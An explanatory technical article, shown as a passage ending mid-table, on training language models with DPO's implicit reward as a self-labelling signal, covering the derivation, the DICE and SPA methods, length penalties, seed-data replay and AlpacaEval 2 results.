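# Training a language model further on preference labels from its own DPO implicit reward

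## How can a model trained with DPO score its own responses?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has marked the better one. Training makes the model more likely to write responses like the marked ones. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which needs a second network to score responses. DPO doesn't need that network, but it still provides a way to score responses. Anyone with the models from before and after DPO can divide the probability the trained model gives a response by the probability the original model gives it. The logarithm of that ratio, times a constant, is the response's implicit reward.

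Rafailov and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether a DPO-trained model could label its own responses, and so make use of prompts that nobody had annotated. The best-known attempt is DICE, introduced in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024). It ranks a model's new responses by implicit reward, then runs DPO again on the ranked responses.

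### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred response and a rejected response. The model being trained is called the policy, written π, and it defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. It generates a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the log-probability of the response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. This is why even short responses have large negative log-probabilities.

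Pairs record choices, and training needs scores. The usual bridge is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response y has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a labeller preferring response 1 to response 2 depends on the two rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Equal rewards give a chance of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding 10 to both rewards changes nothing, because the chance depends only on the gap between them, and DPO depends on this fact. This model of preferences is an idealisation. For example, no set of rewards fits a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

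In RLHF, engineers train an explicit reward model, usually a copy of the language model with one extra layer that outputs a number. They adjust it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to write responses that score highly.

### The objective and its exact solution

A policy that chased reward alone would soon find odd text on which the reward model gives high scores by mistake. RLHF therefore maximises the average reward minus a penalty:

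average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The reference model π_ref is normally the model that training started from. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over responses sampled from the policy π. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. The constant β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and prevents the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

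This problem has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Dividing the objective by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of

log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − r(x, y) / β

The reward term can move inside the logarithm, which leaves π(y | x) divided by π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β). That denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because it does not add up to 1 over all responses. Dividing it by its own sum, Z(x), makes it one. The quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence between π and this new distribution, minus log Z(x). Since Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide, the best policy is

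π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best policy reweights the reference model's probabilities by reward. When β is 0.1, an extra 0.1 of reward multiplies a response's weight by about 2.7.

### From the solution to the implicit reward

RLHF reads that equation from right to left, from a known reward to a policy. Rafailov and colleagues read it the other way. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

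r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is a nuisance. Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could possibly write, which nobody can compute. But it depends on the prompt alone. When two responses answer the same prompt, both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and subtraction removes it:

r₁ − r₂ = β log(π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)) − β log(π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x))

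Bradley-Terry needs nothing beyond this difference. Substituting it into the formula for the preference probability, and taking the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded choice, gives the DPO loss for one pair, with y_w the preferred response and y_l the rejected one:

loss = −log σ( β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) )

Training lowers this loss by raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The gradient gives the most weight to pairs that the current policy's implicit reward ranks wrongly, because each pair's weight is σ(r_rejected − r_preferred), where r is the implicit reward.

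The implicit reward is the solution without its constant term: β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). Computing it takes one pass of the response through the trained model and one through the reference model. Every DPO run already computes these rewards, and the sample code in Rafailov et al. returns them alongside the loss.

Dropping the constant makes implicit rewards comparable only between responses to the same prompt. A response that scores 0.3 on one prompt may not be better than one that scores 0.1 on another. This doesn't matter for building preference pairs, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt.

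Rafailov and colleagues prove that the log-ratio form is general enough to express what people want, because for any reward function there is some policy whose log-ratio equals that function, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. The theorem does not guarantee that a particular training run finds that policy. The reward equals the log-ratio exactly at the optimum, but a real model only approaches the optimum, using a finite set of preference pairs. The derivation also gives no guarantee for responses unlike those in the set. Experiments have produced conflicting results on how the resulting labels compare with those of a separate reward model.

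### A worked example

Suppose β is 0.1, the default in the original paper, and a DPO-trained model has written two responses to one prompt.

| | Log-probability under the policy | Log-probability under the reference | Difference | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | −42 | −45 | 3 | 0.30 |
| Response 2 | −38 | −39 | 1 | 0.10 |

The margin (the difference between the two implicit rewards) is 0.20. Since σ(0.20) is about 0.55, the model's implicit reward implies a 55% chance that a labeller would choose response 1. A self-labelling loop would record response 1 as preferred.

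Yet the policy is about 55 times as likely to write response 2, whose log-probability is higher by 4. The score can still favor response 1 because it measures how much DPO changed each response's probability. Before DPO, response 2 was about 400 times as probable as response 1. Training then made response 1 about 20 times as probable as it had been, and response 2 almost 3 times. A response can be improbable for reasons that have little to do with quality, such as unusual phrasing or length. Dividing by the reference probability removes the part of that improbability that the two models share.

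The choice of β affects the confidence of the preference but not which response ranks higher. With β at 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the same log-probabilities would give a margin of 1.0 and a probability of 73%, still in favour of response 1. The 55% preference in this example is weak, but the label passed to DPO records only that response 1 won.

### Offline data, on-policy data and iterative DPO

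In its original form, DPO is an offline method. It trains on preference pairs collected beforehand, often with responses sampled from a different model, and the dataset stays fixed while the policy changes. As training proceeds, the policy begins to write responses unlike any in the dataset. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), an early analysis of this problem, points out that a finite dataset cannot cover the whole space of prompts and responses.

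On-policy responses are sampled from the current policy, so labels on them bear on what the model does now. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the advantage for a simplified class of policies. To reduce the error to ε, a learner that samples only from the starting model needs on the order of 1/ε² labels in the worst case. A learner that samples a fresh, large enough batch from each updated policy needs only on the order of log(1/ε). The proof assumes that labels are drawn from the true preferences, and a model that labels its own responses cannot provide such labels.

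Iterative DPO puts on-policy sampling into practice. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, were early to extend DPO in this way, and the loop has since settled into a common form:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Have a labeller score them, and pair the best with the worst.
3. Run DPO on the new pairs.
4. Return to the first step with the updated policy.

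Strictly speaking, the responses are on-policy only at the start of each round, since the policy moves during training while the batch stays put.

The rest of the loop doesn't depend on who or what labels the responses. The pseudocode in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) accepts either of two reward definitions and leaves every other step the same. People can provide the labels, but they are slow and too expensive for millions of comparisons. An explicit reward model is the common substitute. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) describe a version in which engineers first fit a preference model to the offline pairs and then use it to label every later batch.

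LLM-as-a-judge replaces the trained scorer with a prompt that instructs a language model to grade or compare responses in words. The judge may be an outside model, as in online AI feedback, where a language model picks between two new samples at every training step (*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, 2024). The judge may also be the policy itself. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) report in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* that when Llama 2 70B graded its own responses over three rounds, its grading improved along with its answers.

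The implicit reward can label responses using only the policy and its reference model, without a judging prompt or an additional network. It gives a continuous score, whereas a prompted judge often gives a whole-number grade. But unlike a frozen reward model, which applies the same standard in every round, the implicit reward changes whenever DPO updates the policy, so a mistake in one round can affect the labels in the next.

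### AlpacaEval 2 and its two win rates

Much of the evidence about these loops comes from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2. For each of its 805 instructions, the model under test writes a response, and a judge compares it with a response from a fixed baseline, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo. The judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, outputs a probability that the tested model's response is better. The average of these probabilities is the raw win rate. The baseline scores 50% against itself by construction.

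Raw win rates favor longer responses. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured this effect by adding one sentence to the baseline model's prompt. Its win rate against its own ordinary responses fell to 22.9% when they asked it to be concise and rose to 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible. Their length-controlled win rate estimates what the result would have been if both responses had been equally long. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from which model wrote the response, the difference in length, and the difficulty of the instruction, then set the length term to zero and average the predictions. With this correction, the baseline's win rate under the same two prompts ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%, and the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models,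 rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

Raw and length-controlled win rates can differ widely. On the March 2024 leaderboard, a Mistral model trained with DPO, which returned the best of 16 samples, had a raw win rate of 34.9%, against 15.8% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Its responses were more than twice as long as GPT-4's. After the correction for length, the Mistral model had a win rate of 30.0% and GPT-4 had 30.2%. Any training loop that lengthens responses can therefore show a large gain in raw win rate with little improvement in quality, so the length-controlled rate deserves more weight.

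Even with length control, the judge is still a language model. tatsu-lab's *alpaca eval*, the benchmark's software package, comes with a warning that automatic evaluators may favour style over factual accuracy. Dubois and colleagues tried Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as judges on a handful of models and got the same ranking each time, but the win rates shifted. Mistral Large scored 32.7% with GPT-4 as the judge and 45.5% when it judged its own responses.

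Newer judges avoid some of these faults. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 of them on another benchmark, MT-Bench, and found almost no correlation between verdicts and response length. Some still favoured a response because of its position in the pair, a bias that AlpacaEval counters by randomising the order. Raw agreement with people also overstates how well the judges match human judgement, because some agreement arises by chance. A judge that matched human verdicts 85% of the time scored only about 0.48 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 at perfect agreement.

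AlpacaEval 2 results are also noisy. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four newer models judge the benchmark ten times each, with identical inputs and the sampling temperature at zero, and used the raw win rate. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed an average of 5.3% of its verdicts between any two runs. These changes mostly cancelled out in the totals, and the four judges largely agreed on the broad order of the ten models. But across the benchmarks in the study, four to six of every nine pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were statistically indistinguishable under the main judge, chiefly because each benchmark has a limited number of prompts. A gap of about one point between two training methods on AlpacaEval 2 is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

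## How does DICE turn the implicit reward into new training data?

DICE starts after an ordinary DPO run and uses only the model from before the run, the model from after it, and the run's preference pairs. Chen and colleagues posted the method in June 2024 and published a revised version at the ICLR conference in 2025. They added two corrections to the plain loop of sampling, ranking and retraining: a length penalty and a replay of old pairs. They tested the loop without either correction on only one model, which barely improved.

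### One round, step by step

A self-labelled round in DICE goes as follows:

1. The current policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, using prompts from the seed preference data.
2. The implicit reward scores each response by comparing its probability under the current policy with its probability under that policy's predecessor.
3. After a deduction for length, the highest-scoring response becomes the preferred one in a new pair and the lowest-scoring response becomes the rejected one.
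4. Seed pairs take the place of a fixed share of the new pairs.
5. DPO trains the current policy on the mixture, with a frozen copy of that same policy as the reference model.
6. The updated policy begins the next round.

DICE does not use the other 14 responses. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses gives wide margins and avoids most near-ties. It also magnifies any consistent bias in the score, because a small bias can decide which of 16 responses ranks first.

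Chen and colleagues ran the loop on two models: Zephyr-7B-beta, which is based on Mistral 7B, and Llama-3-8B-DPO, which is based on Meta's Llama 3 8B. Both had been through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and then DPO on UltraFeedback, a set of about 60,000 preference pairs. The labels in UltraFeedback come from AI, so the seed data contained little direct human judgement. For the loop, Chen and colleagues drew a random subset of about 10,000 pairs. Each round trained for 300 steps of 32 pairs, so the policy saw each of the round's 9,600 pairs once. The whole experiment ran on eight A100 GPUs.

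Generating 16 responses to each of 10,000 prompts produces 160,000 responses per round. Zhang and colleagues point out that repeated generation and annotation make iterative DPO expensive. The implicit reward lowers the cost of annotation but not of generation.

The reference model in step 2 changes from round to round. Write π₋₁ for the supervised model from before DPO, π₀ for the model that DPO on the seed data produced, and π₁ for the policy after the first self-labelled round. The first round scores responses with β log(π₀ / π₋₁), which reflects what DPO learned from the seed labels. The second round uses β log(π₁ / π₀), which reflects only what the first self-labelled round changed. Scoring against the oldest model would keep both parts, because the logarithms add:

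β log(π₁ / π₋₁) = β log(π₁ / π₀) + β log(π₀ / π₋₁)

The last term is the first-round score, which DICE leaves out of the second round. Information from the seed labels can therefore influence the second-round labels only to the extent that π₁ relearned it in training.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, tested the choice of reference model in a similar loop across five languages. The average length-controlled win rate was 16.52% after the first round. After the second round, it was 18.24% with the original supervised model as the reference for scoring, but only 16.74% with the previous round's model. Yang and colleagues suggest that a recent reference lets the reward follow the policy's own drift, including towards longer responses. DICE might therefore have gained more from its second round with a fixed reference,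 though nobody has tried this on DICE in the same setting.

### The length penalty

When Chen and colleagues ranked the first round's responses by implicit reward alone, the preferred responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. They suspect this is because preference labels tend to favour verbose answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because their plot of UltraFeedback, the dataset that produced the implicit reward, shows almost no difference in length between preferred and rejected responses.

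*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) offers a better account, based on measurements from *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). The implicit reward correlates only weakly with length on preference data like the pairs the policy was trained on, but the correlation is substantial on responses sampled from the trained policy, which are the only kind a self-labelling loop scores. This is possible because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so a slight average increase in log-probability per token adds up to a large reward over a long response.

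DICE subtracts a charge for every character:

r_LR(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − α|y|

Here |y| is the length of the response in characters and α sets the strength of the penalty. Each value of α gives a different ranking and so a different set of pairs. Chen and colleagues look for the value at which the average length difference between preferred and rejected responses is closest to zero:

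α* = the α that minimises | average of (|y_w| − |y_l|) |

Suppose the policy has written three responses to a prompt, with these scores:

| | Length in characters | Implicit reward | Score with α = 0.002 | Score with α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 1,800 | 9.0 | 5.4 | −9.0 |
| Response B | 1,000 | 8.0 | 6.0 | −2.0 |
| Response C | 600 | 3.0 | 1.8 | −3.0 |

Without a length penalty, A beats C and is 1,200 characters longer. With α at 0.002, B beats C and is only 400 characters longer. With α at 0.01, B beats A and is 800 characters shorter. A has the highest implicit reward, but the strong penalty makes it the rejected response, so DPO will train the policy away from it.

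The search takes little compute. The rewards and lengths are already known, so testing another α only requires ranking the same responses again. The main text of the DICE paper describes a random search and the appendix a Bayesian optimiser, but the choice hardly matters because there is only one number to find. More important, the search does not use a benchmark. In the first round, it gave an α of 0.023, which changed the average gap from 1,031 characters to −21.

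The average length difference can be zero even when the two responses in each pair differ in length. If half the preferred responses were 500 characters longer than the rejected ones and the other half were 500 characters shorter, the dataset would be perfectly balanced by the search's measure, but length could still determine many individual labels.

Chen and colleagues tested the penalty on Zephyr, which had a length-controlled win rate of 12.69% before the loop began. The runs below used one round of training on self-labelled pairs only. Two left the labels unpenalised and instead put a length term in the DPO loss, a method that *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* introduced.

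| Treatment of length | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Average response length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.32 | 15.37 | 2,570 |
| Penalty on the labels, α = 0.023 | 18.88 | 19.31 | 2,109 |
| Penalty on the labels, α = 0.046 | 14.40 | 9.08 | 876 |
| Penalty in the loss, weight 0.02 | 16.30 | 19.16 | 2,629 |
| Penalty in the loss, weight 0.05 | 16.03 | 16.14 | 2,030 |

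The plain loop gained 0.63 points, too little to distinguish from noise on this benchmark. Ranking the same responses with the length penalty raised the gain to 6.19 points. Doubling the penalty cut the average response to 876 characters and lost most of that gain, so the penalty's strength matters a great deal, and the automatic search for it contributes to the method's success.

Both runs with a penalty in the loss beat the plain loop but scored more than two points below DICE. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, a penalty in the loss shortens a model's outputs, but in 11 of 12 such settings length still explained 19 to 37% of the variance in the implicit reward on the policy's own samples. A model that writes shorter responses can therefore still produce biased labels in the next round, which is another reason to correct the labels directly.

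Yang and colleagues reused DICE's search for α, with a separate value for each language, and saw a smaller benefit from the penalty. After one round, the average length-controlled win rate over their five languages rose from 12.27% to 16.52% with the penalty and to 14.25% without it. Responses averaged 2,024 characters with the penalty and 2,474 without it. The loop can therefore sometimes improve the model without the penalty.

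### Replaying the seed data

The implicit reward only approximates what people prefer. A policy trained only on its own rankings may also lose some of what it learned from the seed data, which is called catastrophic forgetting. A common remedy is experience replay, which mixes old examples with new ones. DICE takes a fraction γ of each round's pairs from the seed data and keeps the total at 9,600, so with γ at 0.5, a round uses about 4,800 seed pairs and 4,800 new ones.

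The mixture balances a weakness in each kind of pair. The new pairs have noisier labels than the seed pairs, but their responses are close to what the policy writes now. Other models wrote the seed responses, some of which the current policy would hardly ever produce.

Chen and colleagues tried several values of γ and measured each on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problem-solving queries. Arena-Hard's usual judge was too expensive, so they used Mistral Large, an open model with 123 billion parameters. The AlpacaEval 2 figures below that can be checked against other results are from the better of the two rounds.

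| Share of seed pairs (γ) | Zephyr, AlpacaEval 2 | Zephyr, Arena-Hard | Llama 3, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.88 | 17.6 | 26.93 | 39.1 |
| 0.10 | not tested | not tested | 27.55 | 39.1 |
| 0.25 | 17.87 | 16.1 | 24.78 | 33.3 |
| 0.50 | 20.71 | 18.4 | 23.59 | 32.2 |
| 0.75 | 16.90 | 14.9 | 22.57 | 27.4 |
| 1.00 | 13.40 | 13.0 | 22.50 | 24.5 |

The best share of seed pairs (γ) was 0.5 for Zephyr and 0.1 for Llama 3. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the new data, because the Llama model writes better responses and so needs fewer old ones. Llama's scores fit this explanation, since they fall steadily as γ rises above 0.1. Zephyr's scores are harder to interpret. A share of 0.25 did worse than 0, and 0.5 did better than either, which looks partly like noise.

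The table also bears on a weakness in the experiment. Chen and colleagues chose γ for each model by its score on AlpacaEval 2, the benchmark on which they report their main results, while the methods they compared with DICE had no such setting to tune. Trying five or six values and keeping the best will raise a score somewhat even when the setting has no effect. To address this, they chose γ on one benchmark and tested it on the other, then swapped the two, and the same value scored best both times.

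This is a reasonable check, but some of the wins were very narrow. For Llama 3, the Arena-Hard scores with γ at 0 and at 0.1 are equal to one decimal place. Zephyr's scores of 17.6 and 18.4 have overlapping 95% confidence intervals of about ±1.5 points. With the length penalty in place, the evidence that replay helps is therefore weak. The clearest benefit came in Zephyr's second round. With no seed pairs, the model never improved on its first-round 18.88%, but when half the pairs were seed pairs, it rose from 19.03% to 20.71%. Replay helped more when Chen and colleagues removed the penalty. Using half seed pairs then raised Zephyr's first-round result from 13.32% to 15.92%.

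The top row supports the main result better than the cross-check does. With γ at zero, DICE still beat the starting model by 6.19 points for Zephyr and 8.73 for Llama 3, so tuning γ on the benchmark can explain at most a small part of the gain. Chen and colleagues also picked β on AlpacaEval 2, from the values 0.01 and 0.1, but they did the same for every method they compared.

### Results after two rounds

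An alternative to DICE is to train the DPO model for longer on its original preference pairs. Chen and colleagues tried this both with a fixed reference model and with one updated after each round. They also ran a version of Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding loop, in which the policy acts as judge and gives grades from 0 to 5. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and scores on Arena-Hard.

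| Method | Zephyr, AlpacaEval 2 | Zephyr, Arena-Hard | Llama 3, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.69 | 10.17 | 18.20 | 22.32 |
| Offline DPO, round 1 | 13.40 | 14.13 | 20.22 | 24.78 |
| Offline DPO, round 2 | 4.96 | 1.89 | 21.04 | 24.04 |
| Offline DPO with updated reference, round 1 | 13.40 | 13.10 | 22.29 | 22.2 |
| Offline DPO with updated reference, round 2 | 4.58 | 5.15 | 22.50 | 23.55 |
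| LLM-as-a-judge, round 1 | 15.36 | 13.96 | 20.30 | 26.46 |
| LLM-as-a-judge, round 2 | 14.14 | 13.47 | 21.80 | 27.99 |
| DICE, round 1 | 19.03 | 18.15 | 25.08 | 33.52 |
| DICE, round 2 | 20.71 | 18.45 | 27.55 | 39.13 |

Two rounds of DICE raised Zephyr's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 8.02 points and Llama 3's by 9.35. These gains are far larger than a difference of about one point, which is too small for the benchmark to resolve. Arena-Hard, which uses harder questions and a judge from another company, also showed gains for both models, including nearly 17 points for Llama 3. Most of the improvement came in the first round, especially for Zephyr, which gained only 0.3 points on Arena-Hard in the second. A third round lowered both models' AlpacaEval 2 scores.

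Comparing DICE with the starting Llama 3 model overstates the benefit of the self-labelled data. Further training on the old pairs, with no new responses or labels, raised the model's score from 18.20% to 22.50%. That is nearly half of DICE's gain of about nine points, so the self-labelled data accounts for only about five. On Zephyr, one more round on the old data added 0.71 points, and a second made the model far worse than it had been at the start, which Chen and colleagues attribute to stale data and overfitting.

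The comparison with LLM-as-a-judge is weaker evidence about the two labellers than the table suggests. Yuan and colleagues had trained their model to grade responses, while Chen and colleagues prompted the base models directly. DICE also had replay, and the judge did not. The length penalty made no difference to the judge because its grades already gave pairs of balanced length, so the search for α returned zero. On Zephyr, DICE without penalty or replay reached 13.32% after one round, below the judge's 15.36%. Adding only replay raised this to 15.92%, slightly above the judge, and adding only the length penalty raised it to 18.88%.

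On Llama 3, the judge gained 3.60 points over two rounds. Chen and colleagues call this improvement minor and suspect the cause is the coarse 0-to-5 scale, which often cannot separate responses when most of them are good.

Responses seem to have grown longer despite the penalty. Llama 3's raw win rate was below its length-controlled rate at the start (15.50%) and above it at the end (30.99%). Its final length-controlled rate was higher than those of Google's Gemini Pro (24.38%) and Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B (22.92%) on the leaderboard at the time. This was a striking result for an 8-billion-parameter model in 2024, but it reflects the preferences of one judge and is weak evidence that the model was more capable than Gemini Pro.

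The new pairs are also useful outside DPO. Chen and colleagues trained Zephyr on the first round's data with three other losses that use preference labels, and with each one it scored higher than when trained on seed data alone: 18.51% versus 14.83% with IPO, 14.88% versus 13.92% with KTO, and 15.92% versus 13.51% with a hinge loss.

### Replications and later comparisons

No later work has repeated DICE exactly, but several groups have run similar loops. In the most similar one, a multilingual experiment, Yang and colleagues started from the same Llama-3-8B-DPO model as DICE. They translated 3,000 UltraFeedback prompts into Spanish, Russian, German and French, and sampled ten responses to each prompt in each language. To score a Spanish response, for example, they paired it with the English prompt plus an instruction to answer in Spanish, which kept the reward close to the English data the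 model had learned its preferences from. They also added a term to the DPO loss that directly raises the probability of the preferred response, instead of using seed pairs.

In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) used implicit-reward labelling as a baseline for their own method. They ran three rounds on Mistral 7B, each with 4,000 new prompts and four responses per prompt. They started from a model that had undergone supervised fine-tuning but not DPO on seed preferences.

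| Experiment | Starting model | Rounds | Length-controlled win rate in English (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Zephyr-7B-beta | 2 | 12.69 to 20.71 | 8.02 |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-DPO | 2 | 18.20 to 27.55 | 9.35 |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-DPO | 2 | 17.24 to 21.19 | 3.95 |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 2 | 23.48 to 28.12 | 4.64 |
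| Yang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B trained with KTO | 2 | 14.99 to 15.19 | 0.20 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Mistral 7B, supervised only | 3 | 10.66 to 14.15 | 3.49 |

The multilingual loop also improved English results, but its gain was less than half of DICE's from the same starting model. The raw win rates ended almost level, though, at 31.38% and 30.99%, which suggests that more of the apparent progress in the multilingual run came from longer responses. The runs differ in too many ways to isolate a single cause, but training on five languages at once may have reduced the English gain. The multilingual run's average gain across all five languages was 5.97 points.

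When KTO replaced DPO for both the starting model and each round, the loop raised the five-language average from 12.12% to 15.29% but barely improved the English result.

In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the win rate fell from 10.66% to 10.43% in the first round, and the gain came in the next two. This makes sense because the model had no seed DPO run, so its first scores could not draw on any preference labels. Chen and colleagues had named a poorly trained implicit reward as the main way DICE could fail.

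The comparison with other labellers is cleaner here than in the DICE paper, because all the baselines shared one training recipe. After three rounds, LLM-as-a-judge was back at its starting score of 10.74%, while the implicit reward had reached 14.15% and a strong external reward model 15.91%. Zhou and colleagues' own method, which trains on a pair only if the implicit reward and the judge agree on it, reached 24.92%.

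*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* also reports that a smaller model, the instruction-tuned Gemma 2B, improves over successive rounds, whether the labels come from the implicit reward or an explicit reward model. *IRIS* (2026) extends the idea to models that answer questions about images, using the implicit reward to choose training pairs with the aim of reducing hallucinated details. It adds a round of supervised fine-tuning before the self-labelling so that the reward ranks responses grounded in the image above invented ones.

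In the experiments that measured knowledge and reasoning, the loop left both almost unchanged. Over three rounds, the Mistral model of Zhou and colleagues went from 59.65% to 59.61% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 37.45% to 37.68% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They attribute the flat scores to a low learning rate and to training prompts largely unrelated to the tests. Yang and colleagues saw equally small changes on four multilingual tests and considered this a good result, since preference training sometimes damages such abilities.

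## How few human labels can start the loop?

DICE started from models that had already trained on about 60,000 labelled pairs. In *Spread Preference Annotation* (SPA), Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) started a similar loop with only 2,000 pairs, or 3.3% of UltraFeedback. SPA raised a 7-billion-parameter model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.03% to 15.39%. It also worked with about 500 labels, though the gain was smaller. Later reruns have given very different results, some barely above noise.

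The paper describes the seed labels as human, but they come from UltraFeedback, where AI produced the labels. The experiments therefore show how few labels the loop needs, regardless of their source.

### One round of SPA

The starting model was Mistral 7B after supervised fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues trained it with DPO for three epochs on the 2,000 seed pairs, then ran three self-labelled rounds on 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 fresh prompts. These came from the rest of UltraFeedback, without its responses and labels. Each round has three steps:

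1. The current policy writes two responses to each prompt, of at most 300 tokens each.
2. The implicit reward decides which one counts as preferred.
3. DPO trains the policy on the new pairs for one epoch, with softer labels for the most doubtful pairs.

SPA uses two reference models. The DPO loss in step 3 compares the policy with a frozen copy from the start of the round, as in DICE. But the score in step 2 always compares the policy with π_init, the supervised model from before any preference training. In round i, the score is β log(πᵢ₋₁(y | x) / π_init(y | x)). In every round, the score therefore includes what the policy learned from the seed labels, whereas DICE's score includes it only in the first round.

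SPA has no length penalty and does not replay seed pairs. It also takes less compute per prompt because it samples only two responses. Its three rounds need 116,000 responses in total, fewer than DICE generates in one round. On four A6000 GPUs, generation, scoring and training took five to six hours per 10,000 prompts, or roughly 30 hours in total. But the two responses may be about equally good, in which case the label is close to random.

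### Softening the doubtful labels

SPA finds doubtful pairs by checking how strongly the policy agrees with each label during training. The policy's confidence in a label is p(y_w preferred to y_l), the probability whose negative logarithm is the DPO loss.

SPA flags a pair (z = 1) if its confidence falls in the lowest 10%, with the cutoff estimated from the 50 most recent pairs. All other pairs have z = 0. The loss for one pair is then

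loss = −(1 − αz) log p(y_w preferred to y_l) − αz log p(y_l preferred to y_w)

When z = 0, this is ordinary DPO. When z = 1 and α = 0.1, the value Kim and colleagues used, the training target is 90% confidence in the label instead of 100%.

The softened loss is a mild correction. In ordinary DPO, the gradient that widens a pair's margin is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the policy's confidence in the label. The softened loss changes this to 0.9 − p, so at 50% confidence the factor falls from 0.5 to 0.4. A wrong label still pushes the policy in the wrong direction, though slightly less strongly, and the change affects only a tenth of the pairs.

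At the start of a round, the policy and its reference are identical, so every pair has a confidence of 50%. SPA flags no pairs until 20% of the training steps have passed.

There is another difficulty, which is that the policy checking the labels descends from the model that assigned them, and probably shares its mistakes. SPA therefore measures confidence with an extrapolated model. Before a language model outputs probabilities, it computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible next token. SPA combines the logits of the policy, h, with those of the reference, h_ref:

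h_extrapolated = (1 + λ)h − λh_ref

This step amplifies the changes training has made so far. The exact solution of the RLHF objective implies that the result approximates a policy trained with β divided by 1 + λ, which would have moved further from the reference. Kim and colleagues set λ to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 in the three rounds. The step needs no extra passes through either model, because DPO already computes both sets of logits.

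It's doubtful that this provides an independent check, though. If the same formula applied to the log-probabilities of whole responses, it would multiply every margin by 1 + λ, leaving the order of the pairs and the least confident tenth unchanged. SPA can flag different pairs only because it converts the logits back into probabilities at each token.

Kim and colleagues added the components one at a time. The last column gives the score on MT-Bench, 80 two-turn questions whose answers GPT-4 grades out of 10.

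| Training | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the 2,000 seed pairs | 9.03 | 7.68 | 6.81 |
| Plus self-labelled rounds | 14.41 | 19.91 | 6.86 |
| Plus softened labels | 14.70 | 19.94 | 7.09 |
| Plus extrapolated confidence | 15.39 | 21.13 | 6.94 |

Of the 6.36 points gained, 5.38 come from the self-labelled data and only 0.98 from the treatment of doubtful labels. Chance could easily produce a 0.98-point difference. When Kim and colleagues drew the 2,000 seed pairs at random three times, SPA's length-controlled win rate after two rounds was 16.23%, 13.77% and 16.38%.

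### Longer responses and a weak third round

| Stage | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Average response length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
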